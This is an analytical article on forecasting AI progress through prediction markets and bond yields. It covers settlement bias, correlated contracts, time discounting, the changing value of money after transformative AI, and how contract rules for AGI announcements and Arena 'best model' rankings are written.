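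Asterisk found only dozens of contracts tracking AI, with about $25 million in total trading. Much of that trading was on which company would have the best model on a given date, and some of those contracts lasted just a week. Asterisk judged them too low in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or design a regulation. A good calibration score on such contracts would mostly show that traders can read the current rankings.

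Counting more AI milestone contracts as they settle can make people confident in a wrong answer, for two reasons.

### Contracts that pay early

A contract on whether something will happen by 2030 can settle "yes" as soon as the event occurs, but it can usually settle "no" only when the deadline passes. So nearly all such contracts that settle before 2030 will settle "yes", whether or not their prices were accurate.

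Suppose an exchange lists 100 such contracts, each priced at 40 cents with a deadline five years away. Suppose too that the price is exactly right, so 40 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the five years.

| End of year | Settled "yes" | Settled "no" | Still open | "Yes" as a share of settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 92 | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 84 | 100% |
| 4 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 100% |
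| 5 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |

The traders' prices in this example were perfect, but a researcher who collected only the settled contracts after two years would find that every event priced at 40 cents had happened. She might conclude that traders badly underestimated AI progress, because her sample omits the 84 contracts still open. Only 24 of those events will happen, so a fair price for them has fallen to 24/84, or about 29 cents.

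Manifold's contracts on science Olympiads show the same thing on a small scale. On 22 July 2025, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* had settled "yes" for mathematics and informatics, and the other six subjects were still open. On 7 February 2026, more than a month after the deadline, Manifold still listed all six as open at 4% to 7%. Scoring only the settled contracts that day would have given two golds out of two. If the other six later settled "no", as traders expected, the full record would be two out of eight.

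Contracts on AGI can produce the opposite error when an exchange lists one for each year. Until AGI arrives, every contract that reaches its deadline settles as "no". A researcher checking the record through 2028 would find that traders had overestimated AI progress every year, even if they had correctly expected AGI in 2029 with a small chance of an earlier arrival.

The remedy is to choose contracts by their deadline and wait until that date to score any of them, including those that resolved early. For some contracts that means waiting until 2030. A researcher who wants results sooner can use contracts tied to a fixed event, such as one year's Olympiad, because "yes" and "no" outcomes are settled at about the same time. This gives a fair sample of short-term forecasts but doesn't test long-term ones.

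### One pace of progress

The outcomes of AI contracts tend to be correlated, because faster chips, larger training budgets or a better training method can bring many milestones forward at once. Even after every deadline has passed, a hundred AI contracts will therefore provide much less evidence about the markets' accuracy than a hundred contracts on unrelated events.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent tests. If n outcomes are equally uncertain and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average varies as much as the average of

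n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent outcomes. With 100 contracts and a correlation of 0.3, that is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. The figure of 0.3 is an illustration, not a measurement. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Number of contracts | No correlation | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

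If the contracts have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, going from 10 contracts to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than one independent test. The total can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many contracts the exchange lists.

To see how correlation between questions affects a calibration study, suppose AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each of 100 milestones has a 77% chance of happening by its deadline, and if it is slow, each has a 23% chance. The outcomes of any two milestones then have a correlation of about 0.3. Traders who can't tell whether progress will be fast or slow should price every contract at 50 cents.

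But about 77 of the 100 milestones will happen in the fast case and about 23 in the slow one, so the researcher will find an error of about 27 percentage points either way. If she treats the contracts as independent, she will calculate a standard error of 5 points and conclude that the prices were badly wrong. Allowing for the correlation raises the standard error to 28 points, so an error of 27 points is unremarkable.

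In the misses of 2021 to 2025, Hypermind's forecasters, Wei, Christiano and the people behind the median Olympiad dates all expected slower AI progress in mathematics than occurred. Because their forecasts covered the same few years in the same field, one unexpectedly fast period could account for most of the misses, so they should not be counted as four independent failures. Le found a milder version of this problem in political markets, where the outcomes of different races often share a cause.

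Some properties of AI prices are easier to test than their overall level. If traders can tell easy milestones from hard ones, milestones priced at 70 cents should happen more often than those priced at 30 cents, whether progress is fast or slow. Researchers could also study contracts that compare developers. Manifold's *Google beats OpenAI in the IMO 2025?* lists one that was priced at 47%, on whether a Chinese-made AI would by the end of 2025 beat an earlier score by OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

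Even that contract depends partly on the general pace of AI progress, because o3's score was fixed and faster progress across the field would make it easier to beat. A contract on which of two companies scores higher on the same day depends less on that pace, so its price is of little use for predicting when either company will reach a distant milestone.

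## Why might the price of a distant AI milestone differ from its probability?

Suppose a trader buys a contract that pays a dollar if an AI milestone happens within ten years. She pays now but may wait a decade for the dollar, even if she is right. The price can differ from the probability for two reasons, even if everyone in the market has sensible beliefs. First, her money could have been earning a return elsewhere. Second, a dollar may be worth more or less to her if the milestone happens than if it doesn't.

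### The cost of waiting

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added waiting to Manski's model, in which traders care only about expected gain and stake their whole budget. Write D for the compound return, meaning what one dollar invested elsewhere would have grown to by the date the contract pays. A trader who puts the probability at q can buy "yes" at price p and expect q dollars at the end. If she invests the same money elsewhere, she gets pD. She therefore buys only if

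q > pD.

A "no" contract costs 1 − p and pays with probability 1 − q, so she bets against the event only if 1 − q > (1 − p)D, which is the same as

q < 1 − (1 − p)D.

Anyone whose belief lies between these two limits stays out of the market. The gap between them is D − 1, whatever the price.

At 4% a year, D is 1.04¹⁰ = 1.48 over ten years. If the price is 50 cents, traders buy only if they put the chance above 74% and sell only if they put it below 26%. Even a trader certain that the event will happen pays at most 1/1.48, or 68 cents, for "yes". Someone certain that it won't happen likewise pays at most 68 cents for "no", so they have no reason to push the price of "yes" below 32 cents. The table gives the limits for other waits, assuming 4% a year and no interest on stakes.

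| Years until the contract pays | D | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 4 cents | 96 cents |
| 2 | 1.08 | 8 cents | 92 cents |
| 5 | 1.22 | 18 cents | 82 cents |
| 10 | 1.48 | 32 cents | 68 cents |
| 15 | 1.80 | 44 cents | 56 cents |
| 20 | 2.19 | No trade | No trade |

D exceeds 2 when the payout is more than about 18 years away. Two people certain of opposite outcomes will then each pay less than 50 cents, so their stakes won't add up to the dollar owed to the winner.

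Waiting also moves prices that are inside the limits. Suppose 100 traders have equal budgets, and 20 of them put the chance at 95%, 60 at 80% and 20 at 20%. If the contract pays immediately, the price settles at 80 cents. If they have to wait, the price falls until some of the 60 traders in the middle are willing to buy, which happens at 0.80/D. That is 77 cents with a one-year wait, 66 cents with five years and 54 cents with ten. The traders' beliefs are the same in every case and average 71%.

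Page and Clemen proved that a small cost of waiting pulls prices towards 50 cents when beliefs cluster around a single peak, as they often do. High prices fall because people buying a favourite tie up more money than those betting against it, so they drop out first. Simulations with 10,000 risk-averse traders gave the same result. With other patterns of belief, the price may not move. For example, if beliefs are spread evenly from 40% to 100%, the price is 62.5 cents whether the wait is zero or ten years, although only a fifth of the traders still take part at ten years.

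In the model, both sides wait equally long, but most AI contracts can pay out on "yes" before the deadline. On a ten-year contract, someone sure that the milestone will arrive in five years can pay up to 82 cents for "yes". Someone sure it will never arrive still has to wait the full ten years and won't sell "yes" below 32 cents. Waiting therefore distorts the prices of unlikely milestones more than those of likely ones and makes the unlikely ones look too probable.

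### Evidence from Intrade, Kalshi and PredictIt

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 and ran for more than a few weeks. The average market lasted 205 days and the longest 649. Because many markets depended on the same event as others, Page and Clemen sorted them into 597 independent groups. They then drew ten prices at random from each group, which kept the heavily traded presidential contracts from dominating the sample.

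Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. This bias toward 50 cents was stronger in prices recorded more than 100 days before the end. It was also much stronger in politics, where events at those two prices happened 10.9% and 92.8% of the time. Heavier trading made no significant difference.

The gap between price and probability is in the direction the model predicts, but ordinary interest rates are too low to explain its size. A buyer who pays 80 cents for a contract that pays out 87.4% of the time earns about 9% on average. Interest at 4% a year comes to only 2.2% over 205 days, about a quarter of that gain. Page and Clemen checked this by testing simple betting rules on the later half of the data. Buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it returned 9.55%, and the profit disappeared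 only for a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year.

They suggest two reasons why traders might be so impatient. People who enjoy betting would rather use their money many times than lock it up once. And someone who makes 2% on each trade can earn more than 10% in five quick trades, but not while their money is tied up in a slow contract. Either reason would discourage trading in a contract on AI ten years away. If traders demanded 15% a year, D would pass 2 for contracts of five years or more, and nobody would trade them.

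Intrade's customers also traded at prices that the model rules out. At 5% interest, nobody interested only in profit should trade above 95 cents or below 5 cents with a year to go. Some may have been betting for fun, and others may have wanted to use the price to send the public a message. Page and Clemen point out that such people could be the only ones left trading at extreme prices in a long-term market. An extreme price on a distant AI contract could then reflect a few people's motives more than informed opinion.

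Le found that the bias also grows with longer waits on newer exchanges. On Kalshi, the calibration slope, averaged over subjects and trade sizes, rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. The table shows the slopes for longer waits.

| Subject | Kalshi, a week to a month ahead | Kalshi, over a month ahead | Polymarket, over a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
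| Sport | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Finance | 1.42 | 1.20 | Too few contracts |
| Weather | 1.20 | 1.37 | Too few contracts |
| Entertainment | 1.11 | 0.96 | Too few contracts |

Waiting can't be the main cause of the bias in politics. Kalshi's political slope is 1.83 for trades made between two days and a week before the outcome, when 4% a year costs a trader less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar. On Polymarket, the political slope is close to 1 at the longest horizon. Sport fits the model better. Its slope on Kalshi is near 1 for trades in the last week and higher for earlier ones, and a sports bettor who locks up money for months gives up the chance to bet it on hundreds of other matches. Long-running contracts might differ from short ones, so Le repeated the analysis on 2,859 contracts that people traded at every stage. The sports slope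 still rose, from 0.89 in the last day to 1.37 more than a month before the outcome.

Restocchi, McGroarty and Gerding examined 3,363 political contracts on PredictIt from 2014 to 2016 in *The Temporal Evolution of Mispricing in Prediction Markets*. Contracts that lasted more than 50 days showed no significant favourite-longshot bias on average, while shorter ones did. On the final day, though, the bias was larger for longer contracts, and was about two and a half times as large in the longest group as in the shortest. They suspect that press coverage of important events attracts late bettors who follow the favourite.

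This weakens the case for a simple rule that more time means more bias. It contradicts Page and Clemen less directly than it seems to, because the price histories that Restocchi and colleagues plot cover only about the last 50 days, even for contracts that had been open for two years. The model concerns the time a contract has left, not its total length.

None of these studies tests markets that last a decade. Intrade's longest market ran for less than two years, and Le's last group begins at one month. Extending the fitted results to ten years would not be reliable either. In one of Page and Clemen's regressions the bias grows with each extra day, so the fitted line would put every price close to 50 cents within five years at most, whatever the probability. The ten-year limits of 32 and 68 cents therefore follow from assumptions about traders, with some support from much shorter markets.

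### Interest, loans and early sale

The obvious remedy is to pay interest on stakes. Suppose an exchange invests the money from both sides and gives the winner the dollar plus what it has earned. Waiting then costs a trader only the difference between her return elsewhere and the exchange's rate. Over ten years at 4%, the limits become:

| What the trader could earn elsewhere | Effective D | Lowest price | Highest price |
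|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.00 | 0 cents | 100 cents |
| 5% a year | 1.10 | 9 cents | 91 cents |
| 8% a year | 1.46 | 31 cents | 69 cents |
| 15% a year | 2.73 | No trade | No trade |

Paying interest on traders' stakes compensates those who would otherwise keep the money in a savings account. It does little for someone who expects 8% from shares, and even less for a skilled trader who can make 15% on short contracts. The opinions of these last two might improve the price most.

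Kalshi and Polymarket have both offered interest of around 4% a year, Kalshi on cash and open positions and Polymarket on selected long-dated contracts. Exchanges can change or stop these payments, so a buyer of a ten-year contract can't count on ten years of interest. Page and Clemen note that long contracts on Intrade remained biased even though it paid a bank rate on balances above $20,000. Most traders presumably had less than that, so this wasn't a fair test of paying interest, but Page and Clemen think an exchange might need to pay considerably more than a bank does.

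Lending traders part of their stake is another approach. Manifold has at times lent people back some of the play money they had tied up in open bets, so that they could use it elsewhere. If a site lends a share L of the stake without interest and collects it at settlement, the trader buys when

q > p × (L + (1 − L) × D).

If a trader borrows half the stake, the ten-year multiplier falls from 1.48 to 1.24, and the limits widen from 32 and 68 cents to 19 and 81. A play-money site can create the currency it lends. On a real-money exchange, somebody has to supply the cash, will normally want interest on it, and loses money if the trader bets wrongly and can't repay. Play money has the same underlying problem because, although it earns no bank interest, a good player who locks it up for ten years gives up the bets she could have won in the meantime.

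Traders can also sell before the contract settles. Page and Clemen acknowledge that their model leaves this out. Suppose the price is 60 cents with ten years to go, and a trader expects news within two years that will convince everyone the milestone will be reached. With eight years left, buyers who could earn 4% a year at the bank would pay up to 73 cents for a contract they were sure would pay a dollar. If she sells at that price, she makes 22% in two years, compared with about 8% at the bank.

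But a trader who sells early leaves the buyer to wait out the remaining eight years. The highest price worth paying rises by exactly 4% a year, so someone who buys at that limit and sells at a later limit earns what a bank would have paid. Selling early therefore rewards people who can predict what other traders will think next year. A person who is right about 2036 but expects no convincing evidence before 2035 gains almost nothing from it. She also has to find a buyer, which is hard when a contract trades as thinly as Polymarket's on an AGI announcement. Replacing one long contract with a chain of short ones would avoid the long wait but change the question that traders answer.

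Long contracts also depend on the exchange surviving. Intrade stopped trading in March 2013 after finding financial irregularities, so a ten-year contract bought there in 2005 could not have reached its end date. If traders see a 2% chance each year that the exchange will fail and pay nobody, a dollar promised in ten years has a 0.98¹⁰ = 82% chance of being paid. The effective D rises from 1.48 to 1.81, and the limits narrow to 45 and 55 cents. This is a pessimistic case, because failed exchanges sometimes return part of the money, but even a small yearly risk adds up over a decade. The Iowa exchange has survived for decades, but its low limit on stakes makes it of little use to anyone hoping to profit from long research.

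### What a dollar is worth after the milestone

Paying interest on stakes would not solve the second problem, which is that some AI milestones could change how much people need money. A benchmark score has little effect on most people's finances. But if a contract on AI that can do any job pays out, some of the winners will be living in a much richer economy and others will have lost their jobs.

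Let π be the probability of the event, m₁ the value to a trader of an extra dollar if it happens, and m₀ the value if it doesn't. Setting waiting aside, a buyer at price p gains 1 − p dollars with probability π and loses p dollars otherwise. She is indifferent when π(1 − p)m₁ = (1 − π)p × m₀, which gives

price = πm₁ / (πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀).

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) uses the general theory of asset prices, which gives the same formula. In that theory, an asset's price is its average payout after weighting each possible future by the value of money in that future. The formula above is the price of a dollar paid only if the event happens, divided by the price of a dollar paid for certain on the same date.

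This relationship is easiest to apply using odds, because the odds implied by the price equal the true odds multiplied by m₁/m₀. An event with a 30% chance has true odds of 3 to 7.

| Value of a dollar if the event happens (m₀ = 1) | Situation | Price of a 30% event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody is alive to collect | 0 cents |
| 0.25 | The trader expects to be much richer | 10 cents |
| 1 | Her finances are unaffected | 30 cents |
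| 2 | She expects to lose income | 46 cents |

These values aren't extreme. A common assumption, which Andrews and Farboodi use for some estimates, is that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of a person's spending. Someone who expects to spend twice as much after the event would value a dollar then at a quarter of its usual worth. Someone who expects her spending to fall by about 30% would value it at double its usual worth, and for her the contract works as insurance.

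An illustrator who fears for her job and a shareholder in an AI company can trade with each other even if they agree that the chance is 30%. The illustrator would pay up to 46 cents for "yes", and the shareholder would sell it for anything over 10. Both are better off at a price of 25 cents or of 40, though neither price matches their estimate of the probability. A trade in an ordinary market usually suggests that two people disagree or have different information, but here it may only show that one of them needs insurance.

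The same bias affects estimates of probability from a price. A price of 10 cents implies a probability of 10% if the event doesn't change traders' finances, about 31% if a dollar is worth a quarter as much to them afterwards, and about 5% if it is worth twice as much. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing who is trading and how they expect AI to affect them.

The price of a narrower milestone can have some of this bias if the milestone tends to arrive together with larger changes. Suppose a benchmark result has a 30% chance and, in a fifth of the futures where it occurs, the economy has grown so much that a dollar is worth a quarter of its usual value. The average m₁ is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and the price is 27 cents. For most contracts that exchanges now list, a distortion this size would be hard to detect among the other errors.

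A contract that pays if AI kills everyone should trade near zero whatever the risk, because nobody would be alive to collect. The risk of extinction also lowers the price of contracts on milder milestones. If a milestone has a 30% chance and a fifth of those cases end in extinction before the contract pays, the price is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.70), or about 26 cents, which is the milestone's probability given that somebody survives to collect. Andrews and Farboodi observe that extreme abundance would have the same effect, because people who can have anything they want gain nothing from another dollar.

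### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Bond prices do reflect the futures that a contract's price misses. A government bond promises its owner a dollar in every future, so if money becomes worthless in some of them, the bond's price falls and its yield rises. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, used this in a forum post to examine whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, then developed the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

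They consider two outcomes. In one, AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year. In the other, AI causes human extinction. People who expect to be far richer later have less reason to save now, and people who expect to die have no reason to save for afterwards. Either way lenders become scarcer and borrowers have to offer more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. In the simplest version of the theory,

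r = ρ + x + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, x the yearly chance of extinction, g the yearly growth in their spending, and γ how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. With growth of 30% it is 31%. A more detailed model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives about 35% for the same growth rate.

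Those rates apply once the boom is under way. Expecting a boom has a smaller effect, which depends on the bond's length. If investors believe there is a 20% chance that extinction or abundance will make a bond's payout worthless, its price falls by a fifth. For a bond that would otherwise yield 2%, that adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly yield over 30 years, or 2.3 over ten. Investors' views on AI could therefore show up in long-term rates, but the effect of a moderate chance of upheaval over 30 years would be hard to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements.

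To support the link with growth, Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with each country's growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, and found that higher yields came before faster growth. They accept that these data points overlap and show only a correlation, so they also used professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries and looked at how rates respond to changes in expected growth, with similar results. All this evidence comes from economies growing at normal speeds.

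In the original post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Readers can't use this argument alone to decide whether to trust market prices on AI, because testing the market's forecast requires a better forecast to compare it with.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) challenges the theory itself, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". The objection has force if AI's benefits come largely as new products. Someone who thinks money will buy an extra 20 years of healthy life in 2045 has a strong reason to save for 2045, however fast the economy grows. Ordinary savers also may not behave as the extinction half of the argument requires. Anyone who spends her pension because the world may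 end will be poor if it doesn't, and many people plan only for futures in which they are alive.

A further objection is that the gains from AI may be shared unevenly. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the summary of a paper by Caleb Maresca, whose model allows AI to affect households differently. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to spend less. Those households resemble the illustrator who buys the contract as insurance. If they matter most in the bond market, investors could expect a boom even when rates are low.

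Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect directly by tracking US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks, although on the simple theory an impressive model should raise them. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for general AI. Yields rarely moved as much around dates picked at random from the same years.

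If the simple theory is right, the average release led investors to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Thirty such releases would lower it by almost 3 points. It is hard to believe that investors' initial estimate was that high, or that they lowered it each time a better AI model came out. Maresca's explanation is more natural, and there are others, such as AI improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer, which Andrews and Farboodi mention. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that their data can't establish what investors expect from it.

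Even that conclusion depends on the choice of events. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. When releases of open and closed models were analyzed together, the effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

Real interest rates have risen since the original post, but apparently not because AI news led investors to expect rapid growth. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, put the increase in the long-run US real rate at about 1 percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in four estimates of that rate over three-day windows around AI releases. If AI were responsible, much of the rise should have occurred in these windows, but the estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government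 borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

Their method would miss an effect on interest rates that builds gradually between releases. A Reuters columnist argues that AI is having such an effect, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. Borrowing on that scale can raise interest rates whether or not the investment pays off, so even if the columnist is right, higher rates would be weak evidence that investors expect explosive growth.

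The level of rates is still informative under the simple theory. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*, investors in May 2026 expected a real rate of about 2% for the five years starting in 2031. If all of that 2% were compensation for the chance of money becoming worthless, the chance would be about 2% a year, or 10% over the five years. Kalshi's prices in April implied a 13% yearly chance of OpenAI announcing AGI. The two figures are compatible if traders expect the announcement to be much less dramatic than extinction or limitless abundance. Maresca's model also shows that the bond figure might be too low.

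Higher interest rates also raise the cost of waiting. If investors came to expect explosive growth and real rates rose to 10%, D over ten years would be 2.59. A ten-year contract that paid no interest would then attract no trades, just when people most wanted a forecast from it.

The two distortions can also combine. Suppose every trader puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 30% and expects a dollar to be worth a quarter as much after AGI. Ignoring the wait for the payout, they would value "yes" at 10 cents and "no" at 90. With a ten-year wait at 4% a year, they would pay only 7 cents for "yes" and 61 for "no". Selling "yes" at 39 cents is equivalent to buying "no" at 61, so nobody would sell "yes" for less than 39. None of them has a reason to trade at prices between 7 and 39 cents, so the last recorded price could stay anywhere in that range for years.

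## Can an AI milestone be defined so that a contract settles cleanly?

Waiting and the changing value of money can distort a contract's price even when everyone agrees on whether the milestone happened, and with AI, people often disagree about that too. A precise rule, such as a given score on a named test, makes a contract easy to settle but may have little to do with what people want to know. A broad term such as AGI is closer to what they care about but leaves the judge a lot of freedom. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even people who define AGI as AI that can match humans at most tasks can disagree about which tasks count and which humans to compare it with.

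Some contract rules are less precise than they look. Kalshi has terms for a contract that pays if a large language model beats a grandmaster at chess, with 16 news organisations as its sources. The payout condition doesn't specify how long the game must last or whether the model may consult a chess program. If a grandmaster lost a one-minute game to a model, traders on both sides could reasonably argue that they had won.

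### Three open questions compared

| Question | What has to happen | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: first "weakly general" AI | One system passes four tests, covering conversation, common sense, school mathematics and a video game | Public results, as Metaculus interprets them |
| Kalshi: OpenAI achieves AGI | OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI | OpenAI |
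| Polymarket: a stated Arena score by the end of 2026 | Any AI model reaches the score on a public ranking | The ranking's website |

Metaculus has the most detailed rule. The system must pass a Turing test hard enough that passing it would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. It must score 90% on a set of sentences that take common sense to understand, and match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. Notes by Matuschak, a software researcher, include a further condition that the system be "unified", which rules out combining a separate program for each test.

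Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counts three of the four tests as passed, leaving only the Atari game. But he credits the passes to three different models (GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5), while Metaculus requires a single system. A newer model could probably pass all three, but someone has to run the tests and publish the results, and AI companies have little commercial reason to train a general model on a game from the 1980s. Forecasters therefore have to estimate partly whether anyone will do this work.

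Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* took its idea from Metaculus but used a looser test, settling "yes" only if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had been reached. One trader bet "no" because of the Atari game and the "unified" condition, as if Metaculus's tests still applied. Another refused to bet because they thought industry experts were biased. The price of 29% combined the views of people answering different questions.

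Metaculus also has a stricter question on AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implied a 76% chance that a system could meet the Metaculus conditions without deserving to be called AGI. Only seven people had traded on the Manifold question, and its outcome depends on whether its author feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

### When does a remark become an announcement?

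Polymarket's AGI contract for 2025 would have paid if OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" had announced that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, the contract's primary source was official information from OpenAI, but it would also use a consensus of credible reporting. The version that runs to the end of 2026 also has several sources, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that it has no rule for conflicts between them. That version was priced at 12 cents in early June.

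When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, made remarks that test this wording. He told reporters that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there".

Someone holding "yes" could argue that a company's president is an official representative, that he was speaking at the company's own press briefing, and that "we're there" is plain enough. Someone holding "no" could reply that he was giving a personal opinion and said only that it "might" be this model. The press coverage doesn't settle the argument. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, attributes that statement to the company, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out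 GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that Brockman considers Astra to be AGI. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI didn't formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

Widening the contract to cover any technology company would make it harder to settle. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus objects that Huang gave neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus has his own ten-point definition and thinks Astra meets one or two of the points. Brockman replied to Huang that the AGI era was beginning, whether people saw it as "this model, the last one, or the next one". That is little help to a judge who must decide whether AGI arrived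 before a deadline.

A company may also have its own reasons to make or avoid such a claim. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* quotes an older OpenAI statement that its board decides when the company has attained AGI and that its licences to Microsoft exclude AGI. Under those terms, an announcement could have cost Microsoft a great deal. The price of an announcement contract therefore reflects a company's legal and commercial interests as well as its technology.

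### "Best AI model" contracts

The most heavily traded AI contracts pay according to a public ranking. By 14 August 2026, traders had exchanged more than $8.7 million on Kalshi's contract on which company will have the best AI at year-end, over 100 times the amount traded on Polymarket's AGI contract in June. The Brazilian sports site Lance!, in *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026), gives that day's leading prices as 66.2% for Anthropic's Claude, 14.5% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 9.4% for xAI's Grok.

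The ranking comes from LMArena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types in a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Only votes cast before the site reveals the names count. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, so that beating a strong model earns more than beating a weak one. On the usual scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

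1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

*Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 1,525 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1,507 for the week of 5 to 11 October. An 18-point lead means voters would prefer Google's model about 53% of the time, so the winner of a "best AI" contract may be only slightly more popular than the runner-up.

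Such small gaps make the treatment of ties important. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, which cover contracts on a named model, use a column called "Rank (UB)", which allows for sampling error. Each score has a margin of error that gives it a range, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose ranges lie entirely above its own. In the October figures, Google's model had a margin of 9 points either way, so its range started at 1,516. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, with a margin of 8 points, ended at 1,515. That one-point gap between the ranges left Google alone in first place, and slightly wider margins would have produced a tie.

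| Contract | Version of the ranking | If models tie for first |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, best AI at the end of 2025 | Style control removed | Every company's contract settles "no" |
| Kalshi, best AI on 28 March 2026 | Style control removed | Highest score wins, then most votes, then earliest release |
| Polymarket, top AI at the end of 2025 | Style control on | First company in alphabetical order wins |
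| Manifold, top AI at the end of 2025 | The "overall" ranking | Joint winners |

The first two rows come from the broker Robinhood's contract summaries, *Best AI at the end of 2025* and *Best AI this week*. The others come from Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* and Manifold's *What organization will top the LLM* (2025). The rule in the first row also affects prices, because if a tie has a 20% chance and pays nobody, fair prices for all the companies add up to 80 cents rather than a dollar.

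"Style control" is a statistical adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of an answer, which can win votes without making the content better. A model that writes long, neatly formatted answers may lead only when the adjustment is off. Kalshi's contract would then settle in favour of one company and Polymarket's in favour of another, on what looked like the same question. No well-documented case exists of a change in Arena's method moving a contract's price, but it could happen. Polymarket's 2025 contract used the website's default setting, so if Arena had switched that default late in December, the favourite could have changed without any company releasing a new model.

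Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms settle the contract on Arena's ranking at 10:00 a.m. New York time on the stated date, and exclude corrections made after the contract expires. If Arena discovered the next day that someone had manipulated the votes, the result would normally stand. Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract uses the same ranking but pays if a company is alone in first place on any day before the deadline. Several companies can meet that condition, so the prices for all the companies can add up to much more than a dollar.

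These contracts depend on which company's model visitors to one website like most on a particular day, which may not be what people mean by the best AI. In the October figures, OpenAI had no model in the overall top ten, a month after Brockman's remarks about AGI. Claude Opus 5.5 led Arena's separate rankings for AI agents and for building web pages. Decisions about access can also affect the result. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks because the US government had ordered it to suspend access for foreigners. The company kept a more powerful model, Mythos 5, restricted to approved organisations.

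The leader can also change quickly. If the prices on Kalshi in August added up to about 100%, traders gave Google and all the other companies outside the top three a combined chance of roughly 10%. By October Google was first, at least in the ranking that IT之家 published. The contract runs until 31 December, so this doesn't prove the August prices wrong, but it suggests that picking the leader several years ahead would be hard.

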